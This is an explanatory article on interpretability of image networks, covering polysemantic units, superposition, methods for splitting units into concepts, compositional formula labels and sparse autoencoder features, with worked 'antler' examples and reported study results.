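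The example also shows how top images can hide the fact that a unit is polysemantic. Suppose each feature appears alone in 1,000 photographs, always at full strength. The first unit's top 1,000 images all show antlers, and its next 2,000 show teapots and violins at about a third of the activation. Anyone who looked at only the top nine images, or even the top 500, would label the unit "antler". Yet two thirds of the photographs with a positive activation don't show antlers. In a collection without any antlers, the top images would be a mixture of teapots and violins.

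The same five features can also produce units that are obviously polysemantic from their top images. If the first unit's axis pointed halfway between antlers and teapots, at 36 degrees, it would respond 0.81 to each of them and negatively to the other three. Its top images would be half antlers and half teapots, like those of the unit for apples and sports. So whether a unit looks polysemantic from its top images depends on how the features line up with its axis.

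The units in a convolutional classifier can't use exactly this arrangement, because their activation function sets negative values to zero. A keyboard is negative on both units, so neither would respond to it. But a real layer has hundreds of units, so the overlaps can be much smaller than 0.31. Olah and colleagues point out that a space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, while the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

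### Evidence from image networks

Superposition predicts that a network will sometimes mix features even though it can separate them. The clearest example from an image classifier is a car detector that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1. The unit detects wheels at the bottom of its window and car windows at the top, and it seems to respond only to cars. In the next layer, which has no equivalent unit, the weights spread the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs.

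The network had a pure car unit before it mixed cars with dogs, which suggests that the mixing was not just a failure to tell them apart. This fits the idea that sharing units frees others for more important tasks. ImageNet contains many dog breeds, so keeping plenty of units for dogs helps the network classify them. However, this is only one circuit, and the saving is the researchers' interpretation of the weights, which they did not measure directly.

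Superposition also predicts that a unit's weaker activations will often come from different features than its strongest ones, as with the teapots and violins. The snow unit, for example, also responds weakly to dog-like animals, and Oikarinen and Weng found that such differences are common. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports that a unit's highest and lowest activations tend to match different categories of concept, and that the network uses several ranges of activation in its decisions. Both findings fit superposition but could also occur without it, since a unit that responds strongly to stags and weakly to bare branches could be an imperfect antler detector.

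Superposition should also decrease when a layer has more units, but the evidence is mixed. The widened AlexNet matched many more concepts, while the larger networks in the nine-network comparison were no easier for people to interpret. A larger network may use its extra units to learn more features instead of separating the ones it has, so the second result doesn't clearly refute the prediction.

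Polysemantic units alone are weak evidence for superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two in its title. In the 45-degree rotation, r₁ responded equally to antlers and keyboards because the features didn't line up with the new axes, even though two variables were enough to represent the two features separately. To show superposition, researchers would have to find more distinct features in a layer than it has units.

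Principal component analysis can't recover all the features when there are more features than units, because it finds at most one component per unit. In the five-feature example, it would find only two. If all five features were equally common and never appeared together, the activations would vary by the same amount in every direction, so the choice of those two components would be arbitrary. Sparse autoencoders avoid this limit by allowing more features than units.

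### Splitting a unit into its parts

Researchers can try to separate the things a polysemantic unit responds to without knowing why it responds to them all. O'Mahony and colleagues group the unit's top images by how the rest of the layer responds to them. The apple and sports unit is in a layer with 2,048 units, so each image has 2,048 averaged activations. Apples and football pitches both activate this unit, but they should activate many of the others differently.

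1. Take the unit's 100 most activating images.
2. Measure the distance between each pair of images, using all 2,048 activations, and merge nearby images into clusters until the remaining clusters are further apart than a chosen threshold.
3. Sort the images into that number of clusters again with a second method, then remove outliers and any cluster with fewer than five images.
4. Average the activations of the images in each cluster and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, called a concept vector, for each cluster.

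For the apple and sports unit, this produced three clusters. One contained only three images, dominated by net-like patterns, and the method dropped it. Images of apples have the highest values along one of the two remaining vectors, and images of sports have the highest values along the other. A synthetic image for the sports vector contains large green areas like playing fields, so "pitch" may be a better label than "sport".

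Eight people, three of them experts, then looked at images for the concepts found in the first eight units. They always picked out the image that belonged to a different concept, and they agreed with the proposed labels 97% of the time. Picking out the odd image was fairly easy, though, because the method had already separated the clusters by distance and removed the outliers. This left only 52 of the original 100 images for the apple and sports unit. The other 48 also activated the unit strongly, and the two labels may not describe them.

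The number of clusters depends on the threshold. The apple and sports unit has three clusters at a threshold of 15 and two at any value from about 16 to 28. For another unit in the layer, which responds to underwater scenes, the threshold determines whether the method separates scuba divers from coral. Finding two clusters is therefore not enough to show that a unit is polysemantic, because someone still has to decide whether their contents are related.

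In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) group the images that most activate a unit by which units in earlier layers drive it. Cat faces and car fronts should activate the same unit through different inputs, such as whiskers for the cats and shiny metal for the cars. The researchers report that grouping by these inputs separates the unit's concepts better than grouping by activations.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) builds on this by dividing a unit into subunits. Suppose a unit responds to both antlers and violins, and four units in the previous layer feed into it. Each of the four contributes its activation multiplied by its weight.

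| Previous unit | Weight | Contribution for a stag | Contribution for a violin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forks | 2 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 0 |
| Fur | 1 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 0 |
| Strings | 3 | 0 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Brown | 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Total | | 13 | 14 |

*DUNE* calculates these contributions for the image regions that activate the unit most and clusters them with an algorithm that sets the number of clusters automatically. It creates one subunit per cluster and divides the original weights among them. Here, the weights for forks and fur go to the antler subunit and the weight for strings goes to the violin subunit. Brown contributes similarly to both, so each subunit gets half of its weight. For the stag, the antler subunit has a value of 8 + 3 + 1 = 12 and the violin subunit a value of 1. For the violin, the values are 1 and 13. The sums are still 13 and 14, so adding the subunits restores the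 original unit exactly.

Bağcı and colleagues tested this mainly on the last layer of DINOv2, a vision transformer. In one version of the experiment, the clustering split 673 of the layer's 768 units. The table compares the original units with the subunits in the main experiment. Coherence is the similarity of a unit's top images, measured with the network's own activations. The prediction score is the correlation between a unit's real activations and those predicted from a single concept. For the last row, three AI models compared pairs of units from twelve methods and judged which unit in each pair had the more coherent top images.

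| | Original units | *DUNE* subunits |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 84.3% | 84.29% |
| Coherence | 36.2% | 64.9% |
| Prediction from one concept | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Comparisons won | 42.8% | 66.9% |

The unchanged accuracy is a practical advantage. One rival method won 78% of its comparisons, but replacing the layer's activations with the method's approximation lowered accuracy to 78.3%. However, the unchanged accuracy is not evidence that *DUNE* found the right concepts, because any division of the weights that adds up to the original, even a random one, would preserve accuracy equally well.

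The other three rows are better evidence because random divisions of the weights did substantially worse on them. The prediction score matters most for labelling because it covers images across the whole range of activations, not just the top. That score more than triples, but a correlation of 0.34 corresponds to only about 12% of the variation in a subunit's activation, so a one-concept label still leaves out most of what an average subunit does.

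The later layers receive only the sum of the subunits, so the unmodified network can't use an antler subunit separately from the violin subunit it is added to. Researchers can still intervene on one of them before the sum. Bağcı and colleagues did this in an image-captioning model, switching off the subunits most responsible for a concept such as "cake". They scored each setting by multiplying the share of captions that no longer mentioned the target by the share of other concepts that stayed in the captions. The best setting scored 0.39, equivalent to about 62% on both measures. Across a range of settings, suppressing subunits preserved more of the other concepts than suppressing whole units did, so the subunits are more selective than the original units, though far from perfectly selective.

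Splitting by contributions can also divide a unit that has only one meaning. InceptionV1 has a unit for dog heads that combines separate detectors for heads facing left and heads facing right. The two directions reach the unit through different inputs, so *DUNE* would probably give it two subunits, although "dog head" describes both. A candidate antler unit could similarly split into moose and reindeer. That split would not be a reason to reject the label, but a cluster of violins would. Violins might appear only among the weaker activations, as in the five-feature example, so the clustering should include images from well below the top of the ranking.

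## Which concepts need more than one unit?

Although concepts can share a unit, some need more than one. The number depends partly on the kind of concept, and at least four kinds involve antlers.

| Kind of concept | Example | A photograph that fits | One that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part | Antler | Shed antler on a floor | Doe |
| Conjunction | Antler on an animal's head | Stag | Shed antler on a floor |
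| Disjunction | Antler or horn | Ibex | Doe |
| Relation | Deer beside a mounted antler | Doe next to a hunting trophy | Stag in a field |

### What one unit can compute

Suppose a unit adds two inputs from the previous layer, "forked shape" and "animal head", with a weight of 1 each and a threshold of 1.5:

output = max(0, forked shape + animal head − 1.5)

If each input is either 0 or 1, the unit computes their conjunction. A stag gives 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, while a branch or a doe gives a negative total, so the unit outputs zero.

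But real activations can exceed 1. A bare branch with many clean forks might raise the first input to 2, and the output is then 2 + 0 − 1.5 = 0.5, the same as for the stag. A threshold of 2 would silence the branch, but also the stag. Different weights don't solve the problem either, because a strong enough forked-shape input can always make up for a missing head. The network can solve it by capping each input x first, which takes two more units per input:

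capped x = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

An input of 2 becomes 2 − 1 = 1, so the branch can no longer reach the threshold alone. The label "antler on an animal's head" could then fit the final unit, but only because other units process its inputs first.

A disjunction is easier. With "antler" and "horn" as inputs and a threshold of 0.5, either input alone can make the unit fire, and a very strong input causes no error. But the unit can fire by mistake when both inputs are weak. Two inputs of 0.3 add up to 0.6, although the picture may show neither antlers nor horns.

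No single unit of this type can compute "one but not both", such as a forked shape or an animal head but not both. If the weights are a and b and the threshold is t, the unit must not fire when both inputs are 0, so t is at least 0. It must fire for either input alone, so a and b are both greater than t. Then a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also fires when both inputs are present. An extra layer makes the computation possible. If s is the sum of the two inputs, then max(0, s) − 2 · max(0, s − 1) is 1 when s is 1 and 0 when s is 0 or 2.

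### How many object parts have a matching unit?

An object part seems like the best candidate for a concept that a single unit could detect, since it doesn't require combining separate objects. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) looked for units that detect 105 labelled parts, such as cow heads and bicycle wheels, from 16 kinds of object. They used an AlexNet retrained to detect objects.

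They counted every peak on a unit's activation map as a detection. A peak's receptive field is usually much larger than the part, so they trained a small program for each pair of unit and part to correct the position and size of the detection box. A detection was correct if the corrected box had an IoU of at least 0.4 with a box around the real part. The score is average precision (AP), which averages precision over all levels of recall, so a unit scores well only if it detects most examples of the part with few false alarms.

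They also searched for the set of units whose combined detections had the highest AP. The table shows the average over all 105 parts for the last convolutional layer.

| Units used | Average AP |
|---|---|
| Best single unit | 19.0% |
| Units with the best individual scores, as many as in the best set | 18.8% |
| Best set found (about 19 units on average) | 24.2% |
| All 256 units | 9.2% |

Combining units helps only if they complement each other. The units with the best individual scores often detect the same version of a part, so combining them adds false alarms but few new correct detections. How much a combination helps varies between parts. For cow heads, a set of 34 units raised AP from 24.6% to 41.7%. For people's heads, one unit reached 58.2% and the search found no better set. For horses' ears, AP rose only from 6.1% with one unit to 6.6% with four.

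Even with combinations, only 34 of the 105 parts passed an AP of 30%, which Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues call a generous threshold. For 71 parts, the best set of units found more than half of the examples, though this doesn't count false alarms. The units often respond to the part but also to many other things.

The test conditions were also favourable. The researchers looked for cow heads only inside boxes drawn around cows, so responses to horses or trees elsewhere did not lower a unit's score. They also used the network's own training images. Because there were so many possible sets of units to choose from, some of the gain from combining units may come from fitting those particular images.

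Larger parts scored higher, with a correlation of 0.7 between a part's relative size and its AP. The exceptions were small parts that are very useful for recognizing the object, such as bicycle wheels. Antlers are thin, but they might also score higher than their size suggests in a network trained to tell deer from horses, because they help distinguish the two.

Human annotators found more parts than the AP test did. They looked at each unit's ten most activating images for each kind of object and named what at least seven of the images had in common. They identified 59 of the 105 parts, as well as 29 that the dataset doesn't label. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute the difference to the annotators seeing only the strongest activations. Even so, for each kind of object, an average of only 7% of units matched a part. One unit responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures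 of cows and paws in pictures of cats.

### One unit against a weighted combination

In *Net2Vec*, Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi compared single units with combinations of units for many more concepts, mainly in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They used the Broden images, with 682 concepts to outline and 1,189 to recognize.

For outlining, they count a unit as on (1) at positions where it exceeds its top-0.5% threshold, and off (0) elsewhere. They then learn a weight for every unit in the layer and predict the concept wherever the weighted sum is positive:

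w₁ · on₁ + w₂ · on₂ + … > 0

A unit with a negative weight can rule out a concept. If the "forks" unit has a weight of 2 and the "bark" unit has −3, forks count as antlers only when there is no bark.

This formula has no constant term, so it can't express a rule that two units must be on together. If neither "forks" nor "head" is enough alone, neither weight is positive, so their sum can't be positive either. The combinations in this test are therefore closer to disjunctions that other units can cancel than to conjunctions.

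Fong and Vedaldi used one set of images to choose the best single unit and learn the weights for the combination of units, and another set to test both. The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best unit.

| Convolutional layer | Outlining | Recognizing |
|---|---|---|
| First | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| Second | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| Third | 84.0% | 85.0% |
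| Fourth | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| Fifth | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Fong and Vedaldi, in *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’*, report that combining units improved IoU by up to 0.4 and accuracy by up to 0.5 over single units. For outlining, combinations typically did two to four times as well as single units in networks trained with labels, and five to six times as well in networks trained without them. This suggests that training without labels spreads concepts over more units.

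A combination needs only part of the layer, though. In the fifth layer, outlining was most accurate with about 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Recognizing a scene took about 15 units, and recognition of most other kinds of concept stopped improving by about 50.

When a single unit outlined a concept better than a learned combination of units did, the usual reason was that the combination was poorly trained. Either the concept had very few example images, so the weights overfitted to them, or it filled less than about 1% of the picture. Both could easily be true of antlers, so if one unit outlined antlers better than a combination did, that would be weak evidence that the network represents antlers with one unit.

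The outlining test is also limited because Fong and Vedaldi trained and scored each combination only on images that contain its concept. An "antler" combination would have to find the antlers in a photograph of a stag, but it would never be penalized for firing on a photograph of a leafless wood. The recognition test does include images without the concept, but a combination can succeed on it by adding up evidence from fur, grass and woodland, without any information about antlers. A combination may therefore beat a single unit only because it contains more information about where antlers tend to appear.

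Many of the best single units match several concepts. The supplement lists 13 units in the fifth layer that have an IoU above 0.15 with more than one concept. One of them scores 0.21 for horses, 0.21 for sheep and 0.20 for cows, and seems to respond to the torsos of grazing animals. Another unit is the best in the layer at outlining trains, but the first 26 images in its ranking contain no train.

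### Which animal has the antlers?

To recognize a concept anywhere in a picture, Fong and Vedaldi first average each unit's activation map and then combine the averages, this time with a constant b:

score = b + w₁ · average(A₁) + w₂ · average(A₂) + …

An average records how active a unit was but not where. Suppose the maps have only four positions.

| Photograph | "Head" unit | "Antler" unit | Averages |
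|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Doe beside a mounted antler | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 8 | 2 and 2 |

Both photographs have the same averages, so they get the same score whatever the weights are. Using each map's peak instead also gives both photographs the same values, 8 and 8. Adding more units doesn't help if their maps also contain the same values in both photographs, just in a different order.

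The network therefore has to detect the arrangement before pooling. A convolutional unit can do this because it has separate weights for each position in its window. A unit with positive weights for "antler" in the top row and "head" in the middle would respond more strongly to antlers on a head than to the two side by side. The car detector in InceptionV1 works this way, responding to car windows above wheels. A 3 by 3 window only compares neighbouring positions, so detecting a trophy on the far side of a room would need further layers.

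In a real network, pooled values may still contain some information about arrangement because receptive fields in late layers are large. A "head" unit, for example, might respond a little less to a head with antlers. But that information comes from the units themselves, and weights applied after pooling cannot add it.

### Describing a unit with a formula

A unit that detects "antler or horn" would look like a mediocre detector if researchers could only label it "antler" or "horn". In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas extend Network Dissection with labels that combine several concepts.

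1. Calculate the IoU of the unit's active region with each of 1,105 labelled concepts, as Network Dissection does, and keep the ten best.
2. Combine each of the ten with every concept, using OR, AND and AND NOT.
3. Score the new formulas, keep the ten best and repeat until the formulas reach a maximum length.

OR joins two masks, AND keeps only the pixels they share, and AND NOT removes the second mask from the first. Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels. Antlers cover 60 pixels and horns cover another 60, and the unit is active on 40 of each. "Antler" and "horn" each have an IoU of 40/120 = 0.33, while "antler OR horn" has an IoU of 80/140 = 0.57.

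Mu and Andreas matched the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes to single concepts and to formulas of up to ten concepts. The average IoU was 68% higher with formulas, at 0.099 compared with 0.059 for single concepts. For example, Network Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The unit's ten-concept formula, which includes pitches, volleyball courts and tennis courts but excludes football fields, has an IoU of 0.17.

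They then inspected 128 units and their formulas by hand. They judged that 40 units, or 31%, were polysemantic. The other 88 fell into three groups:

- 50 units combined things with related names, such as skyscrapers, lighthouses and water towers.
- 28 combined things that look alike but have unrelated names. A unit for cradles, buses and fire escapes seems to detect vertical rails, which the dataset doesn't label.
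- 10 detected a narrower version of a labelled concept, such as water that isn't blue.

In the second group, whether a unit seems polysemantic depends heavily on who reads the formula. A unit described as "deer OR tree OR coat rack" looks polysemantic until the reader notices that all three have forked shapes.

The formulas evaluate each pixel independently of the others, which limits the relations they can express. "Antler AND deer" selects antler pixels that belong to a deer, so it excludes a trophy on a wall. But no combination of AND, OR and NOT can express "a deer beside a mounted antler". Mu and Andreas left operators such as ABOVE and BELOW to future work, and Harth added relative position in a 2022 paper.

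Missing labels are easier to deal with than missing relations. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, replace hand-drawn outlines with masks from a segmentation model that accepts any list of words. On a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the resulting formulas matched the units' highest activations about as well as formulas based on human outlines (an average IoU of 0.079 against 0.070). A researcher could therefore add "antler" to the list. The list should also contain "horn" and "branch", because the segmentation model gives each pixel the most likely word on the list and might otherwise mark horns and branches as antlers.

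### Using a formula to fool the network

Mu and Andreas also used formulas to predict how the network would misclassify edited photographs. They looked for units with a large weight for some class and a formula that includes something irrelevant to that class.

One of the units that contributes most to "swimming hole" has the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Making the water in a swimming-hole picture blue changed the answer to "grotto", both in the analysed network and in several others. A unit that contributes to "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer from "corridor" to "clean room", but only in the analysed network.

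These edits are useful evidence because the pictures were not used in the search for formulas. But the examples are hand-picked, and an igloo changes the activations of many units, so the unit with the matching formula may not have caused the error. Repeating the edit with that unit ablated would show whether the error depends on it.

### Different formulas for different activation levels

Mu and Andreas describe only the top 0.5% of a unit's values. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* divides all of a unit's non-zero values into five ranges and finds a formula of up to three concepts for each range.

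In a ResNet-18, a unit's lower activation ranges often match general concepts, such as buildings or sky, and its higher ranges often match more specific objects. The lower activations also tend to surround the object that the higher ones mark. A candidate antler unit might therefore match "antler" in its top range and "head" or "animal" below it, and "antler" could still be a reasonable label.

Other units match unrelated concepts in different ranges. Unit 368, for example, matches windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units and counted a unit as having one meaning only if its labels were related across all five ranges. About 85% failed this test. This is far above the 31% that Mu and Andreas found, but a unit with five labels has more chances to include an unrelated one. La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that the judgements are subjective.

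### Do longer formulas fit by chance?

Raising the maximum formula length can't lower the best IoU, because the shorter formulas are still available. It also adds so many formulas that some will fit a unit's active region by luck. With 1,105 concepts and three operators, there are about 12 billion formulas of up to three concepts, counting different orders separately.

OR offers some protection against this. If the current IoU is 0.06, adding a concept raises it only if the unit is active on more than about 6% of the newly added pixels. By chance, it would be active on only 0.5%. A common concept is unlikely to reach 6% by chance, but a rare one might. For example, if a concept appears at the same size in ten images, the unit can reach 6% overall by being active on 60% of the concept in just one of them.

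Adding an AND NOT term raises the score much more easily. At the same IoU, removing pixels from the label's mask raises the score whenever the unit is active on fewer than about 6% of them. Suppose a unit's label is "deer" and the dataset contains three pictures of deer in snow, none of which happens to activate the unit. "Deer AND NOT snow" then scores higher than "deer", even if snow has no effect on the unit.

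When La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, the formulas were lists of common colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey". In the trained ResNet-18, 93% of the formulas for the lowest activation range were also of this kind, yet that range had the highest average IoU, 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the highest activation range. Large regions overlap a lot by chance. If a unit is active on half of all pixels and an unrelated label covers half, the expected IoU is 0.25/0.75 = 0.33.

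Harth proposed a correction that subtracts the overlap expected by chance before dividing by the union. In this example it gives (0.25 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0. It corrects for region size but not for the number of formulas tried.

La Rosa and colleagues also compared single concepts with three-concept formulas on other measures, using the top 0.5% of values in the ResNet-18.

| Average over units | Single concept | Three-concept formula |
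|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Share of the active region that the label covers | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Share of the labelled area that is active | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Similarity of activations when everything outside the label is hidden | 0.62 | 0.57 |

The IoU rises by more than half, but the formulas cover hardly any more of the active region, and the last measure falls. This is probably because formulas can match the size of the active region better. If a label covers 25% of the active region and 5% of the labelled area is active, the IoU is 0.04. If both shares are 15%, their average is still 15%, but the IoU is 0.08. Much of the improvement in IoU may therefore not mean that the formula explains more of what the unit does.

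Mu and Andreas found that 97% of three-concept formulas belonged to only one unit, compared with 42% of single-concept labels, and took this as a sign that units are specialised. Chance would produce the same pattern, because a long formula can also fit random variation in one unit's activations.

Different formulas can also fit almost equally well. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, built a search that always finds the best formula of a given length. The usual search had missed that formula for 9% of units in a ResNet, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. But the best formulas fit only slightly better. Among the ResNet units where the searches disagreed, the average IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077.

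Some formulas had exactly the same score but different meanings. One was "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit doesn't respond to ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no pictures of ball pits in dining rooms, so there is no evidence for this.

Two controls would distinguish learned structure from chance matches. Researchers could search for a formula on half of the images and calculate its IoU on the other half, where accidental matches should disappear. They could also pair each activation map with the wrong image and repeat the search. If "antler OR horn" has a higher IoU than "antler" on the held-out images, and this gain is much larger than the gains from combining concepts on the mismatched pairs, the unit probably responds to both.

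## Do features found by sparse autoencoders match concepts better than units do?

In a search for formulas, researchers start with a list of concepts and look for combinations that fit a unit. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large set of directions from a layer's activations, without labels, and researchers then look for concepts that fit the directions. A feature is a direction together with the rule that determines when it is active.

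### How an SAE learns its features

The input to a sparse autoencoder (SAE), x, is a list of a layer's activations, either at one position in an image or for the whole image. For example, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) sampled ten positions from each ImageNet photograph. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) describes a common version of the SAE called the top-k SAE.

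1. The encoder computes one number per feature, which is a weighted sum of the activations, and sets negative results to zero: a = max(0, W₁(x − b) + c).
2. The sparsity rule keeps the k largest of these numbers and sets the others to zero. The result is the code, z.
3. The decoder multiplies each number in the code by its feature's direction and adds up the results: x̂ = W₂z + b.
4. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b and c to reduce the loss, which is the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a small extra term. The extra term puts features that never become active to work on the remaining error, so that they don't stay unused.

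Jacquier and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,192 features, of which 32, 64 or 128 could be active for any one image. Older SAEs have no fixed limit. Instead, their loss penalises the sum of the feature activations, which favours having few active features but also makes the activations smaller than they should be.

In the earlier example of superposition, two units stored five features. An SAE with five features could separate them. Its antler feature would have encoder weights of 1.45 and 0 for the two units and a constant of −0.45. A photograph of antlers, with activations (1, 0), would give this feature a value of 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, and photographs of the other four concepts would give it 0.

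Sparsity is the main reason to expect features to correspond to single concepts. A photograph shows only a few of the things a network can recognize, so a few active features can reconstruct its activations if each feature represents one of those things. But the loss measures only reconstruction accuracy and sparsity. If antlers always appeared on deer heads in the training images, one feature for "antlered head" would give a lower loss than separate features for antlers and heads.

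### How an "antler" feature can break up

Two other common problems are feature splitting and feature absorption. In feature splitting, one concept is divided among several narrow features, so an SAE might have a feature for "moose antler" and another for "antler against sky" but none for antlers in general. In feature absorption, a general feature exists but doesn't fire in cases where a narrower one fires instead. An "antler" feature might fire for moose and stags but not for reindeer, because a "reindeer" feature already covers their antlers.

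Absorption makes the code sparser. Suppose that the directions for "antler" and "reindeer" have length 1 and are at right angles, and that a photograph of a reindeer contains both at strength 1. If each direction has its own feature, two features are active and their activations sum to 2. If the "reindeer" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the photograph by itself with an activation of 1.41. Both kinds of sparsity rule therefore favour the single halfway feature.

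Suppose 100 photographs show antlers: 40 of moose, 30 of stags against the sky and 30 of reindeer. After splitting, the "moose antler" feature has a recall for antlers of at most 0.40, even if it detects moose antlers perfectly. With absorption, the "antler" feature misses the reindeer, so its recall is 0.70. Its most activating images would all show antlers, so looking at them wouldn't reveal this gap. Ablating the feature would also leave the network's information about reindeer antlers intact.

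Single units can split concepts too. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) re-examines the curve detectors in InceptionV1 and finds that both the units and SAE features break curve orientation, a continuous property, into many pieces. A method that treats a group of directions as one feature recovered the whole range of orientations in a single group.

### Do learned directions have clearer images?

Two studies of convolutional networks used human judgments to compare units with learned directions, though neither asked people about SAE features. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) scored each direction by the similarity of its top five images, as measured by LPIPS, a program that estimates perceptual similarity. They found that LPIPS predicted people's answers from the nine-network comparison moderately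 well for early layers of a ResNet-50 (an AUC of up to 0.71) but less well for later ones.

They then applied the score to an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. SAE features scored higher than the layer's 256 units, and directions from k-means clustering scored higher still (−0.0159 on average, against −0.0188 for the best SAE, on an arbitrary scale). K-means groups images with similar activations and uses the centre of each group as a direction. This probably gives it an advantage, because the score is higher when images are similar.

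Klindt and colleagues also found that clusters scored higher than units in an untrained network, where images matched mainly in colour. Higher scores alone therefore do not show that the directions are concepts the network has learned. After training, class labels better predicted which images would activate a direction.

In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran the forced-choice test on 80 units of an ImageNet ResNet-50 and on one learned direction for each unit. They recruited 560 people and analysed the answers of 393. The directions came from CRAFT, which factorises activations into a few non-negative parts and has no encoder network. For each unit, they used CRAFT to find ten directions in the layer's activations for the unit's 300 most activating images, and kept the one that was most often the strongest.

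| Experiment | Units | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard forced choice | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Low-activation images from similar classes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Photographs combined with synthetic images | 74.1% | 80.0% |

The second experiment made it harder to find the answer by elimination, because the two sets of reference images no longer showed completely different kinds of object. The directions' advantage over units was nominally largest in this experiment, but the difference from the first was not statistically significant. In all three experiments, the advantage grew in deeper layers, where a unit that responds to antlers would be most likely.

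This is good evidence that a learned direction can have clearer images than the unit it came from. But if a unit responds to both antlers and violins, the selected direction may cover only the antlers, and the test doesn't penalise it for leaving out the violins. Colin and colleagues also describe their test as only a loose proxy for interpretability.

They also measured how much the score for an image's class fell when they removed a unit or a direction. Removing a direction had a larger effect than removing a unit, except in the first group of layers. A direction can involve every unit in the layer, so its larger effect may be partly due to removing more activity.

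### Matching features to annotated attributes

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared SAE features with labels that people had already given to images. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on the final outputs of two vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2. The labelled images came from two datasets, CUB and COCO. CUB has photographs of birds annotated with 312 attributes, such as a striped breast or a cone-shaped bill, and COCO has everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object.

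They counted a feature as present in an image if its activation was above zero, and calculated its F1 score for each attribute. They then compared the best single feature with a coalition of up to three features, built one feature at a time.

1. Choose the feature that best matches the attribute, giving more weight to precision than to recall.
2. Set aside the images with the attribute that this feature already covers.
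3. Choose the feature that best matches the remaining images and add it to the coalition.
4. Stop at three features, or earlier if the F1 score of the coalition no longer improves.

A coalition fires if any of its features fires. Suppose one feature fires for 40 of 100 antler images, another fires for 45 of the other 60, and neither fires for anything else. The better feature alone has an F1 of 0.62, while the two together have a recall of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.92.

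This procedure can repair a split between moose antlers and reindeer antlers. It suits Klotz and colleagues' example less well, a "striped belly" split into a feature for stripes and one for bellies. The coalition would also fire for a striped wing or a plain belly, because it requires only one of the two features, while the attribute requires both.

Coalitions of features matched the annotations better than single features did for all four types of SAE, on both datasets. Choosing the features with the highest individual scores worked badly. For one type of SAE trained on scenes, with up to ten features per label and a dictionary of 256 features, the step-by-step method scored 0.34, while taking the ten best individual features scored 0.08. With a dictionary of 2,048 features, the scores were 0.40 and 0.16.

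These scores are F1 values minus the F1 of an untrained SAE of the same size. The correction is necessary because a larger dictionary offers more chances for accidental matches, which raises scores even for SAEs with random weights. Trained SAEs clearly beat untrained ones but did much worse than classifiers trained on the labels with the same transformer outputs, so those outputs contained information that the SAE features did not isolate.

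### Changing one attribute at a time

A feature that responds to woodland can match "antler" in annotated photographs because antlers and woodland often appear together. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image editor to make pairs of images that differ in a single attribute. In one bird pair, for example, a plain breast becomes spotted while the pose and background stay the same. In the scene pairs, one kind of object disappears. After checks by a classifier and by people, 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs remained.

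The features matched to an added attribute should switch on, and those matched to a removed attribute should switch off:

response score = Δ(added) − Δ(removed)

Each Δ is the share of pairs in which the matched features switch on minus the share in which they switch off. If the features for the added attribute switch on in 60% of pairs and off in 5%, Δ(added) is 0.55. If the features for the removed attribute switch on in 5% and off in 50%, Δ(removed) is −0.45. The score is then 1.0 out of a possible 2. The scene pairs only involve removals, so their maximum score is 1.

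Untrained SAEs scored close to zero on this test, so it is a stricter check than matching. The table shows how dictionary size affected the SAEs trained on CLIP. BatchTopK applies the top-k limit to a batch of images together, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka SAEs contain smaller dictionaries that must also reconstruct the input.

| SAE type | Matching on birds | Response on birds | Response on scenes |
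|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | Rises up to 2,048 features | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Falls in large dictionaries |
| BatchTopK | Peaks at 512 | Follows matching | Falls in large dictionaries |
| JumpReLU | Rises from 256 to 4,096 | Roughly stable | Falls only at 4,096 |
| Matryoshka | Peaks at 256 | Follows matching | Rises up to 2,048, then levels off |

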